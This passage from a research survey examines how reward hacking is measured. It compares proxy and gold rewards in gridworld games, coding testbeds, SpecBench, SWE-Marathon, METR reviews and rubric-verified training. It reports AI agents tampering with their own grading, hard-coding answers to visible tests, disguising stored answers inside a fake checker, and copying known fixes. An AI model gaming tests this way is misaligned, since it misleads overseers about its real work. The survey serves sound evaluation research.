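The observed and hidden rewards in Boat Race are on different scales, so the gap between them needs careful interpretation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model than the trained ones, completed laps without any training on the game and earned about 24 points of observed reward and 48 of hidden reward. The trained models earned 22 points of observed reward by going back and forth. As in the cleaning gridworld, the exploit and the intended behaviour earned almost the same proxy reward, and training converged on the exploit, which was easier to find.

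### Remedies that didn't close the gap

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. Each GRPO group in these runs had only four rollouts, and if none of the four follows the safe route, the update cannot favour it. They tried several changes to training:

- A variant of GRPO that gives credit for individual moves led to the same behaviour in Absent Supervisor.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
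- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference there.
- A small bonus for more varied output changed little, and one ten times larger made training unstable.

The other two games served as a comparison. Their observed and hidden rewards are identical, so a training failure in them can't be a gap between proxy and gold reward. Training worked well at every model size in one of them, Distributional Shift. In Island Navigation, training failed for the smaller models, which learned to walk into the water because drowning ended the game quickly and they lost fewer points for wasted moves.

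Since the prompts don't state the goal, a low hidden reward might mean only that the model didn't know what to do. To test this, the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told. They conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem, but the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the researchers did not repeat the test in the reinforcement learning runs.

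An agent can earn a high gold reward for the wrong reason, even when that reward is exact. In another of the games, the agent should not avoid a square that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward, but when the researchers read its reasoning in the rollouts, they found that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect.

### A coding testbed with a measured base rate

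A testbed posted online in December 2025 applies the same approach to tasks closer to ordinary programming. It trains Qwen3-4B on medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A flaw in the environment lets the submitted code interfere with its own grading. The prompt names the grading function but doesn't mention the flaw.

The gold measure is the full set of original tests, which the model cannot alter. For each rollout, the developers record whether the code passes those tests, whether it tries to interfere with grading, and whether the attempt succeeds. A rollout counts as a hack only if the code passes the altered check and fails the original tests. The separate record of attempts matters because some correct solutions also tamper with the grading, and a comparison of proxy and gold reward would count those as honest.

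Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers contained a hack or an attempt at one. At 256 rollouts per training step, that is about one every four or five steps. The model still learned to hack in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of rollouts on separate test problems, and another 14% were correct solutions that also interfered with grading. The same model trained without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time.

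The behaviour was rare at the start of training, so the prompt probably didn't invite it, and the run without the flaw shows that ordinary coding practice didn't produce it. *SimHack* (2026) uses LeetCode tasks at a larger scale, with 325 training runs.

Other researchers have found hacking harder to produce. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The team varied the settings and the kinds of exploit, and allowed several attempts in some runs. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Qwen3-4B hacked in every LeetCode run but not when Khalifa and colleagues trained it directly on Countdown-Code. Whether a model learns to hack therefore depends heavily on the environment, so a single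 testbed cannot show how prone a model is to hacking in general.

### Are planted loopholes too artificial?

One objection is that researchers put the flaw there and made it easy to reach. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which gives a model write access to its own evaluator, concedes much of this. The design is meant to make hacking observable, and the paper does not claim that production systems work this way. It also says that restricting access to the tests would generally be simpler than the remedy it studies.

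Planted flaws may also distort how hacking develops. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trains models to find loopholes in rules, some from real regulations and others written with planted loopholes. On the planted sets, the share of loopholes found levelled off early, once the model had discovered the main ones. On real regulations, models kept finding new exploits during training after the researchers closed earlier ones. A sudden jump to a high, steady hack rate in a small testbed may therefore occur partly because the testbed contains only one or two flaws.

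One defense of these testbeds is that similar flaws also occur without being planted. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes training environments built from past bug fixes in public software. If their builders prepare them incorrectly, the project history may still contain the fix that the agent is supposed to work out. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studies questions with only a few possible answers, where a model can earn reward without sound reasoning. Even without a planted flaw, accuracy on the training questions pulled ahead of accuracy on the test questions.

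Khalifa and colleagues make a similar defence. They say that other researchers have documented the same kind of write access in production training, and that their 1.2% of hacking examples came unprompted from a widely used model. These points make the setting more plausible but don't show how often such flaws occur.

It can also be unclear whether a model that exploits a planted flaw knows it is doing something wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants detectable hacks in text games, raises this question and deliberately leaves its instructions incomplete, as real instructions often are. The Countdown-Code prompt asks for edited versions of both files and states that reward depends on passing the test, but it doesn't forbid changing the test. When Khalifa and colleagues added a warning against tampering, hacking fell below 20%, but honest performance did not recover. Gold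 reward settled near 40% with a mild warning and fell to zero with a stricter one.

### Does the hacking transfer to other coding tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues' main evidence that the behaviour is not limited to the puzzle is that it transfers to other coding tasks. They took models trained on Countdown-Code and tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, and on a set of LeetCode problems. Each model saw up to three tests per problem but not the rest. The researchers used a second model, GPT-5-nano, to detect solutions that merely reproduced the visible answers, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

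GPT-5-nano judged whether HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. Between the original model and the end of reinforcement learning, the share judged to be hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On the LeetCode problems, the final shares were 10% to 14%. The models had learned to tamper with files on the puzzles, but here they wrote code that fitted the visible tests, so the behavior they carried over was broader than file tampering.

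Another experiment supports a causal link. When the researchers penalized hacking during Countdown-Code training, the share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to as low as 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

The size of the effect is less certain, because these percentages exclude solutions that failed the visible tests. The share of hacks can therefore rise just because the model gets worse at coding. For example, if 4 hacks and 96 honest solutions pass before training, and 4 hacks and 16 honest solutions pass afterwards, the share of hacks rises from 4% to 20% although the number of hacks is the same. Khalifa and colleagues argue that failures on the visible tests provide no information about hacking, but also reporting hacks as a share of all attempts would show how much of the increase comes from fewer honest solutions passing.

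The new tasks also resemble the old one. The HumanEval prompt again supplies a solution file and a test file, asks for edited versions of both and makes success depend on the test, so the experiment shows transfer to other short programming problems in much the same format. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their environment doesn't cover hacking spread over many steps, web agents or software projects with many files.

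Longer tasks are hard to add because the exact gold reward depends on the task being small. A few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 22, but no such check can show that a change to a large program is correct. For such tasks, researchers usually have to use a gold measure that is better than the proxy but still incomplete, such as a larger set of tests that the agent never sees.

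## What do hidden tests reveal about coding agents on long tasks?

An agent that can see the tests for a database or a compiler may write code that passes them and does little else. Researchers therefore keep a second set of tests hidden and compare the two pass rates. A lower hidden pass rate means the visible one overstated how well the code works, but it doesn't prove that the agent gamed the visible tests.

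### Two sets of tests for one specification

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied this design to 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole system. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, for which the researchers' reference program has about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. A SQL database, at about 30,000 lines, is one of the longer tasks:

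1. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and 15 visible tests. Each visible test covers one feature, such as JOIN, which combines tables, GROUP BY, which sorts rows into groups, or HAVING, which filters the groups.
2. The agent writes code, runs the visible tests and revises the code, over a limited number of steps.
3. The researchers run the result on 11 hidden tests that combine the same features. A single query might join two tables, group the rows by a column from one of them, and keep only groups with a high enough total.
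4. They subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate.

The visible pass rate is the proxy reward and the hidden pass rate is the gold reward. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference program passes every visible and hidden test. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that a program that meets the specification should have no gap between the two rates, and they treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

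One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns were available. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the result, the GROUP BY code couldn't find the columns that the JOIN had added.

### Search at run time, with no training

Zhao and colleagues did not update any model's weights. They ran existing coding agents inside an outer loop that repeatedly asked for a better version of the program. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they paired with several models from other developers. The outer loop followed one of three strategies:

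- Linear revises the latest version at each step and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also works along a single chain, but keeps the version with the highest visible score.
- AIDE explores several branches and concentrates on the versions with the highest visible scores.

Autoresearch and AIDE resemble best-of-n sampling in the chat experiments, because they select for proxy reward without changing the policy. However, each version builds on an earlier one, so the best-of-n formula for KL distance doesn't apply. A search also doesn't make the model more likely to hack on its next task, whereas training can. The results therefore apply to training only by analogy.

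In one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version didn't compile anything and returned stored answers for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden tests. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

### Larger programs, weaker models and longer searches

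In most settings, the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, so those tests barely distinguished one agent from another. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

The gap was larger on larger tasks. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that it grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper they give about 27 points, for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. They don't name the statistic in the abstract but presumably mean the same trend, so neither number should be read as the growth of a typical gap. The average gap also rose with size, but the paper gives no rate for it.

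Task size, measured by the length of the reference program rather than the agent's code, explains only about a fifth of the variation (reported R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

Short and long tasks also differ in other ways. Seven of the nine short tasks use Python, while the long ones all use C or Go. A tree search typically took two to four hours, which left far less time per feature for a kernel than for a parser. The reported runs, about 2,000 in total, cover only about 30 reference programs, so the trend rests on many fewer independent cases than a plot of every run suggests.

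Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger average gaps. They matched the stronger models on the visible tests but fell behind on the hidden ones. The agent software also differed, so the larger gaps may not be due to the models alone. Strong models could still have large gaps. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies.

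Longer searches didn't remove the gap. Its interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero at every step. This mean rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and was flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high and often increased. Linear doesn't select versions by visible score, so selection can't be the only cause. The agent's revisions, which respond to failures on the visible tests, probably contribute.

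In an earlier version of the study, the same team asked agents to speed up 43 GPU routines. The visible score was the speed of the routine alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Some of this gap could arise without agents gaming the visible score, because speeding up a routine that takes little of the total running time hardly changes the total.

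### What does the gap measure?

A positive gap has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have gamed the visible tests, it may have failed to make the features work together, or the hidden tests may just be harder. Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking to include all three, but they are more careful when discussing individual programs. They write that the agent that built the SQL database was not deliberately hacking, and that the fault arose from improving one feature at a time.

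Four of the programs they tested show how little the gap reveals by itself:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that returns stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with unconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler developed on a different set of tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Unfinished C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |

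The unfinished compiler has the smallest gap, although the one above it works far better. Some runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because the program didn't work at all. The gap is therefore a poor measure of quality unless it is reported with the hidden score.

Zhao and colleagues read the agents' programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, programs with unconnected features, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, and programs with unconnected features were much more common. Weaker models produced more of the latter and fewer genuine solutions, so their larger gaps seem to reflect poorer engineering more than a greater tendency to cheat.

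The difficulty of the hidden tests is harder to separate from the agent's behaviour. Suppose that each feature of a program works in 95% of the situations a test might create, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, a test that combines four features passes 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and a test that combines eight features passes 66% of the time. If the visible tests cover one feature each and the hidden tests combine four or eight, the gap is 14 or 29 points even without gaming. If the hidden tests for larger systems combine more features, this effect would also make the gap grow with size. The reference program passes every hidden test, so the tests are passable, but they may still be harder than the visible ones.

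The third program in the table, a compiler, shows roughly how large a gap can be without gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and its developers tested it against a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. They never optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap of 14.5 points can't be the result of gaming them.

Almost all of that gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 use invalid programs, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would lose 20 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to a part of the C language that the compiler's development tests did not cover, rather than to a failure to combine features.

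The compiler's 14.5-point gap is probably an underestimate, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the standard collection the developers had used, and the compiler already passed all of that collection. Without those 150 tests, its hidden pass rate would be about 66% and its gap about 31 points. The median gap for AIDE agents on this task was 55 points. One program is a weak baseline, but it suggests that a substantial part of the agents' gap could have arisen even if they had never seen the visible tests.

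### Showing the agent harder tests

Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. If an agent can connect the features but has had no reason to, the extra feedback should help. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, equivalent to about three of its 11 hidden tests. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. It hardly changed on several other tasks, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the combinations were too difficult for the agents.

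The SQL result fits the view that the agents lacked feedback rather than ability, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better program. If the researchers calculated the visible score on the enlarged test set, the harder tests could have lowered that score and narrowed the gap without any change in the code. A rise in the hidden score would be clearer evidence of improvement.

### Hidden tests can be wrong

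The hidden tests are meant to check only what the specification requires. Whether they do is a matter of judgement, and other benchmarks have failed at this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents make changes taken from the history of real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. In a separate review, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, which put the number at 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

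In one task, the prompt gave an example with one leading space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the prompt exactly would fail. Other tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks have reference solutions too, so a benchmark can have them and still have unfair tests.

Honest mistakes can also widen the gap during training, as EleutherAI noted of a verifier whose thin tests let honest but buggy code pass.

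### Attempted exploits in SWE-Marathon

A more direct way to find gaming is to examine what the agent did. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,300 rollouts, in which 13 combinations of model and agent software each attempted 20 tasks five times. The tasks include rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, in another programming language, and building a working imitation of the chat application Slack. The paper estimates that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had 2 to 10 hours, and every combination solved less than 30% of the tasks.

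A language model judge read each rollout's record, submitted files and verifier output, and gave the rollout a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, and a score of 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the verifier. By this measure, agents took a step towards an exploit in 179 rollouts (13.8%) and submitted work with an attempted bypass in 132 (10.2%), none of which earned any reward.

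The rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its rollouts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5%. The agent software also mattered. In an analysis of ten of the tasks, hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2, an open-source alternative. SpecBench's finding that weaker models have larger gaps therefore can't be used to rank models by how often they try to cheat.

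Exploits were attractive partly because attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as honest rollouts on the same task. Some agents turned to exploits only after a long period of real work. In one C compiler rollout, GPT-5.5 gave up on implementing missing language features after more than 500 steps and started producing output to match the visible tests.

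### Why the exploits earned nothing

SWE-Marathon gives agents visible feedback on most tasks, as SpecBench does, but its final reward comes from a stricter verifier with several defences:

- The verifier keeps hidden tests and reference outputs out of the agent's environment until scoring begins.
- Many tasks use more than one kind of check. For the Slack imitation, ordinary tests examine the server, and then another AI agent opens the application in a browser and tries to use it. The reward is the lower of the two results.
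- Most tasks require every test to pass. An exploit that fools most of the roughly 3,600 Kubernetes tests still earns nothing, whereas in SpecBench each additional visible test raises the score.
- The verifier looks for altered test files or tools, and for submissions that secretly hand the work to an existing program. If it finds either, it sets the reward to zero.
- Before release, the developers instructed AI agents to look for ways to cheat. They found and fixed 12 exploits this way.

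The attempted exploits used only what was already on the machine, so blocking internet access would not have stopped them. Searching for suspicious code would not have been enough either, because in one rollout the agent wrote what looked like a real checker for WebAssembly programs but had built the expected test answers into it. This exploit failed because the verifier rebuilt its tests from the specification at scoring time, so the stored answers no longer matched.

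### How much weight can the zero bear?

None of the 132 bypasses succeeded. If they were independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would be about 2.3%. They are not independent, because many used the same few methods on the same tasks, so the true rate could be higher for methods nobody tried.

The judge's access to the verifier's output is a more serious limitation. The judge could recognize an exploit more easily if it had set off an alarm, and a successful exploit that went undetected would look like an honest pass. Desai and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. They also say that the audit can miss code subtly fitted to the visible tests, a failure that a gap between visible and hidden scores can expose.

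The result also comes from agents that were not trained on these verifiers. Training would give a policy many more attempts and reinforce any that succeeded.

Other long coding tasks have proved easier to exploit. Snorkel AI (2026) removed 12 of 100 tasks from an earlier version of its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard because at least one top model had successfully hacked them. This is a share of tasks rather than rollouts, so it can't be compared directly with SWE-Marathon's rate, but it shows that a task's length alone doesn't prevent successful hacks.

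SWE-Marathon's records also suggest that most failures on hidden checks don't involve cheating. In the analysis of ten tasks, the researchers could attribute 526 failures to the agent, and the judge found signs of cheating in 81 of them (15%). More often, the code didn't work (219) or the agent ran out of time (165). In one failure without cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 confidently submitted its work after 34,212 of its own checks passed and none failed, but the official tests included invalid inputs that those checks had wrongly accepted. This rollout would look much like a hack to someone who compared only its results on the two sets of tests.

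### Passing hidden tests without doing the task

A gap of zero doesn't rule out reward hacking. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, examined attempts at GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make existing software run faster. On average, they classified 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. These programs gave the right answers, but the model had sped them up illegitimately, for example by tailoring the code to the test inputs.

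Hidden tests also can't detect whether an agent worked out a correct fix or copied it, because either one passes. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro attempts. The model's score dropped sharply when the evaluators restricted internet access and hid the project's history.

In cases like these, a person or another model has to examine the agent's work as well as its score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with a language model judge on programming problems that were easy to hack. The judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacking, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. SpecBench's unconnected SQL features are more ambiguous, because the code contains real work on every feature but still isn't a usable database.

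## How do expert graders and judge panels serve as the gold standard?

Code can pass every hidden test and still be hard for other programmers to maintain. Much other work, such as answering medical questions, has no test suite. In these cases, researchers use experts' grades as the gold reward, or grades from a panel of strong models as a cheaper substitute.

### Grading checkpoints blind

To follow a training run with expert grades, researchers would proceed roughly as follows:

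1. Choose the tasks in advance and save rollouts on them from several checkpoints, including the starting policy.
2. Remove anything that identifies the checkpoint, and shuffle the rollouts.
3. Have experts grade each rollout against the real goal, such as whether a project could accept the code, without showing them the proxy score.
4. Give some of the rollouts to a second expert and measure how often the two agree.
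5. Never use the grades to train the policy or adjust the verifier.

Shuffling outputs from different checkpoints matters because graders' standards drift. If experts graded the first checkpoint in March and the last in June, stricter grading in June would make it look as if the policy had got worse. Hiding which checkpoint produced the work is difficult, since training can change its length and style enough for an experienced grader to guess.

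Developers may still use the grades to pick the best checkpoint. But they will have picked it partly because its grades were too high by chance, so they need new grades to report how good it is.

Raw agreement between graders can be misleadingly high because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of rollouts and agree on 85% of them. If they had passed rollouts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53. A low kappa can mean that the graders were careless or that nobody defined the goal precisely enough to grade.

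### How many gradings are enough?

Suppose the true gold pass rate is 50% at one checkpoint and 40% at a later one. The developers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the rollouts are independent, they need this many gradings per checkpoint:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

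The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, n is about 385 gradings per checkpoint. Two checkpoints take 770 gradings, or 385 hours of expert time at half an hour each. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 gradings per checkpoint.

Two common problems raise these numbers. Rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so five rollouts on each of 77 tasks give the developers less information than 385 rollouts on different tasks. If the correlation between results on the same task is 0.3, they need 2.2 times as many rollouts, or about 850. Graders also make mistakes. If they mislabel 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the drop from 50% to 40% is measured as a drop from 50% to 42%, and detecting it takes about 610 gradings per checkpoint.

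Grading the same tasks at both checkpoints can lower the cost considerably, because it removes the chance that one checkpoint simply got easier tasks. Let b be the share of tasks that the policy passes at the early checkpoint and fails at the late one, and c the share that it fails early and passes late. The number of tasks needed is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

In each row below, the pass rate falls by 10 points:

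| Tasks whose result changes | Pass, then fail (b) | Fail, then pass (c) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 385 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 228 |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 150 |

In the top row, the results at the two checkpoints are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of gradings needed. In the bottom row, the developers need 300 gradings in all instead of 770. They won't know b and c in advance, but they can estimate them roughly from a small pilot.

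The usual significance test for such pairs is McNemar's test, which excludes the unchanged tasks and checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) applies it to matched pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge) from agents and people. Because pairs from the same project are not independent, the paper also resamples whole projects rather than single pairs.

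### What reviewers think of code that passes its tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human reviews of agents' code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks that had taken the human maintainers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' own tests. It passed those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed the code from one run on each of 15 tasks and judged that none of it was ready to merge.

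Four of the 15 runs passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems and three had poor documentation. One had a fault in its core functionality that the human-written tests missed. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. Because so few runs passed, the result is compatible with a true merge rate as high as 53% among passing runs. The two projects also have unusually high standards, so the same code might have been acceptable elsewhere.

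For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and fixes. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, but concedes that they might have guessed.

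METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated them 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that the final decision depends a good deal on taste. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally consult. Without the human patches as a control, METR would have attributed every rejection to the agents.

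The average test score was 34.9 points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR's headline figure is 24.2 points, because it divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for human patches, so that human patches score 100%. The two figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and 23% won acceptance, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment assumes maintainers are equally harsh on human and AI patches of the same quality. It also depends on a control group of only 47 human patches, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

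For its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This looks reasonable, because when maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 bug reports, they found valid patches for only one of the reports. Under this assumption, the unadjusted gap equals the share of attempts that passed the tests but failed review. A hack rate has the same formula, but calling the gap a hack rate would be misleading, because maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code.

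When experts blind-grade several checkpoints, they see the same task repeatedly, which could make them stricter or more lenient. METR (2026) faced this problem with five models, so it split the reviews into waves in which each bug report appeared at most once, then checked whether patches fared better or worse in later waves. It found no sign of an effect (p = 0.67).

Both METR studies graded finished models. Their proxy was a set of tests the agents never saw, which is the kind of measure SpecBench used as gold, and neither study establishes that the models were trained on those tests. The gaps therefore measure what the tests leave out, and they can't show whether training widened the difference. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell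 to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The models also differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

### Why ordinary merge records are a poor substitute

Real projects often merge pull requests without independent judgement, which limits how well a count of an agent's merged requests can replace paid reviewers. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.6% of merged human requests.

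Even when someone else merges an agent's pull request, the merge may be weak evidence about the agent, because reviewers' comments or direct edits may have rescued the work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to assess the agent. Projects also merge pull requests whose claims nobody has checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code and finds that, for most merged fixes that came with tests, those tests also pass on the old code.

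### Graders who approved more wrong answers after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment in which people graded models' work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the proxy reward imitates human ratings. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. The 35 evaluators recruited for the questions had three minutes to judge each answer, and the 10 computing students recruited for the programs had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know which work came from the trained model.

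The researchers already had a better measure for both tasks. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues could therefore grade the graders:

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
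| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If the researchers had used the evaluators' approval as the gold reward, they would have concluded that training worked. The evaluators weren't being lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540).

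In the programming run, the proxy and the evaluators missed the same kinds of errors. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests for each problem as the training reward. The trained model then produced faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' tests, although it had never seen those tests. Its code was also harder to read, which made evaluators rely on their tests even more.

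Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made the original training setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. In the question-answering task, the training code cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer. Whether this was a bug or a realistic constraint is disputed. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

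The criticism weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for the choice of graders, because the evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained model, regardless of why the model had changed. The study graded the model only at the start and end of training, so it can't show when the evaluators' judgement began to fail.

### A panel of models at every checkpoint

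In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used models as graders to follow whole training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, and every 25 steps they evaluated its answers to a fixed set of 300 questions per subject. One run produced nearly 6,000 of these answers. At ten minutes each, experts would have needed almost 1,000 hours to grade them.

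Each question had its own rubric, and a verifier decided whether the answer met each criterion. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so the proxy reward was the weight of the credited criteria divided by the total weight. For each subject, the team trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

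A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold reward by applying the same rubrics to the same answers, and the team used their unanimous judgements. The panel never influenced training. Before training began, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong verifier matched it on 92% of both.

Proxy reward rose sharply with the weak verifier, while panel reward rose much less and then levelled off. The two rewards stayed close together with the strong verifier.

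To see what the policy was being rewarded for as training went on, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate at each checkpoint:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria for all questions, and w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and only the one with weight 3 is rejected by all three judges, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

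With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak verifier, the rates for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The formula leaves out criteria that the policy already satisfied at the previous checkpoint, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the reward was unearned. A criterion can also count as newly credited just because the policy worded its answer differently. As real improvement slows, these chance changes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria and could raise the rate by themselves. The flat rates under the strong verifier suggest that chance isn't the whole explanation, although random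 changes in wording would also produce more false credits under a weak verifier.

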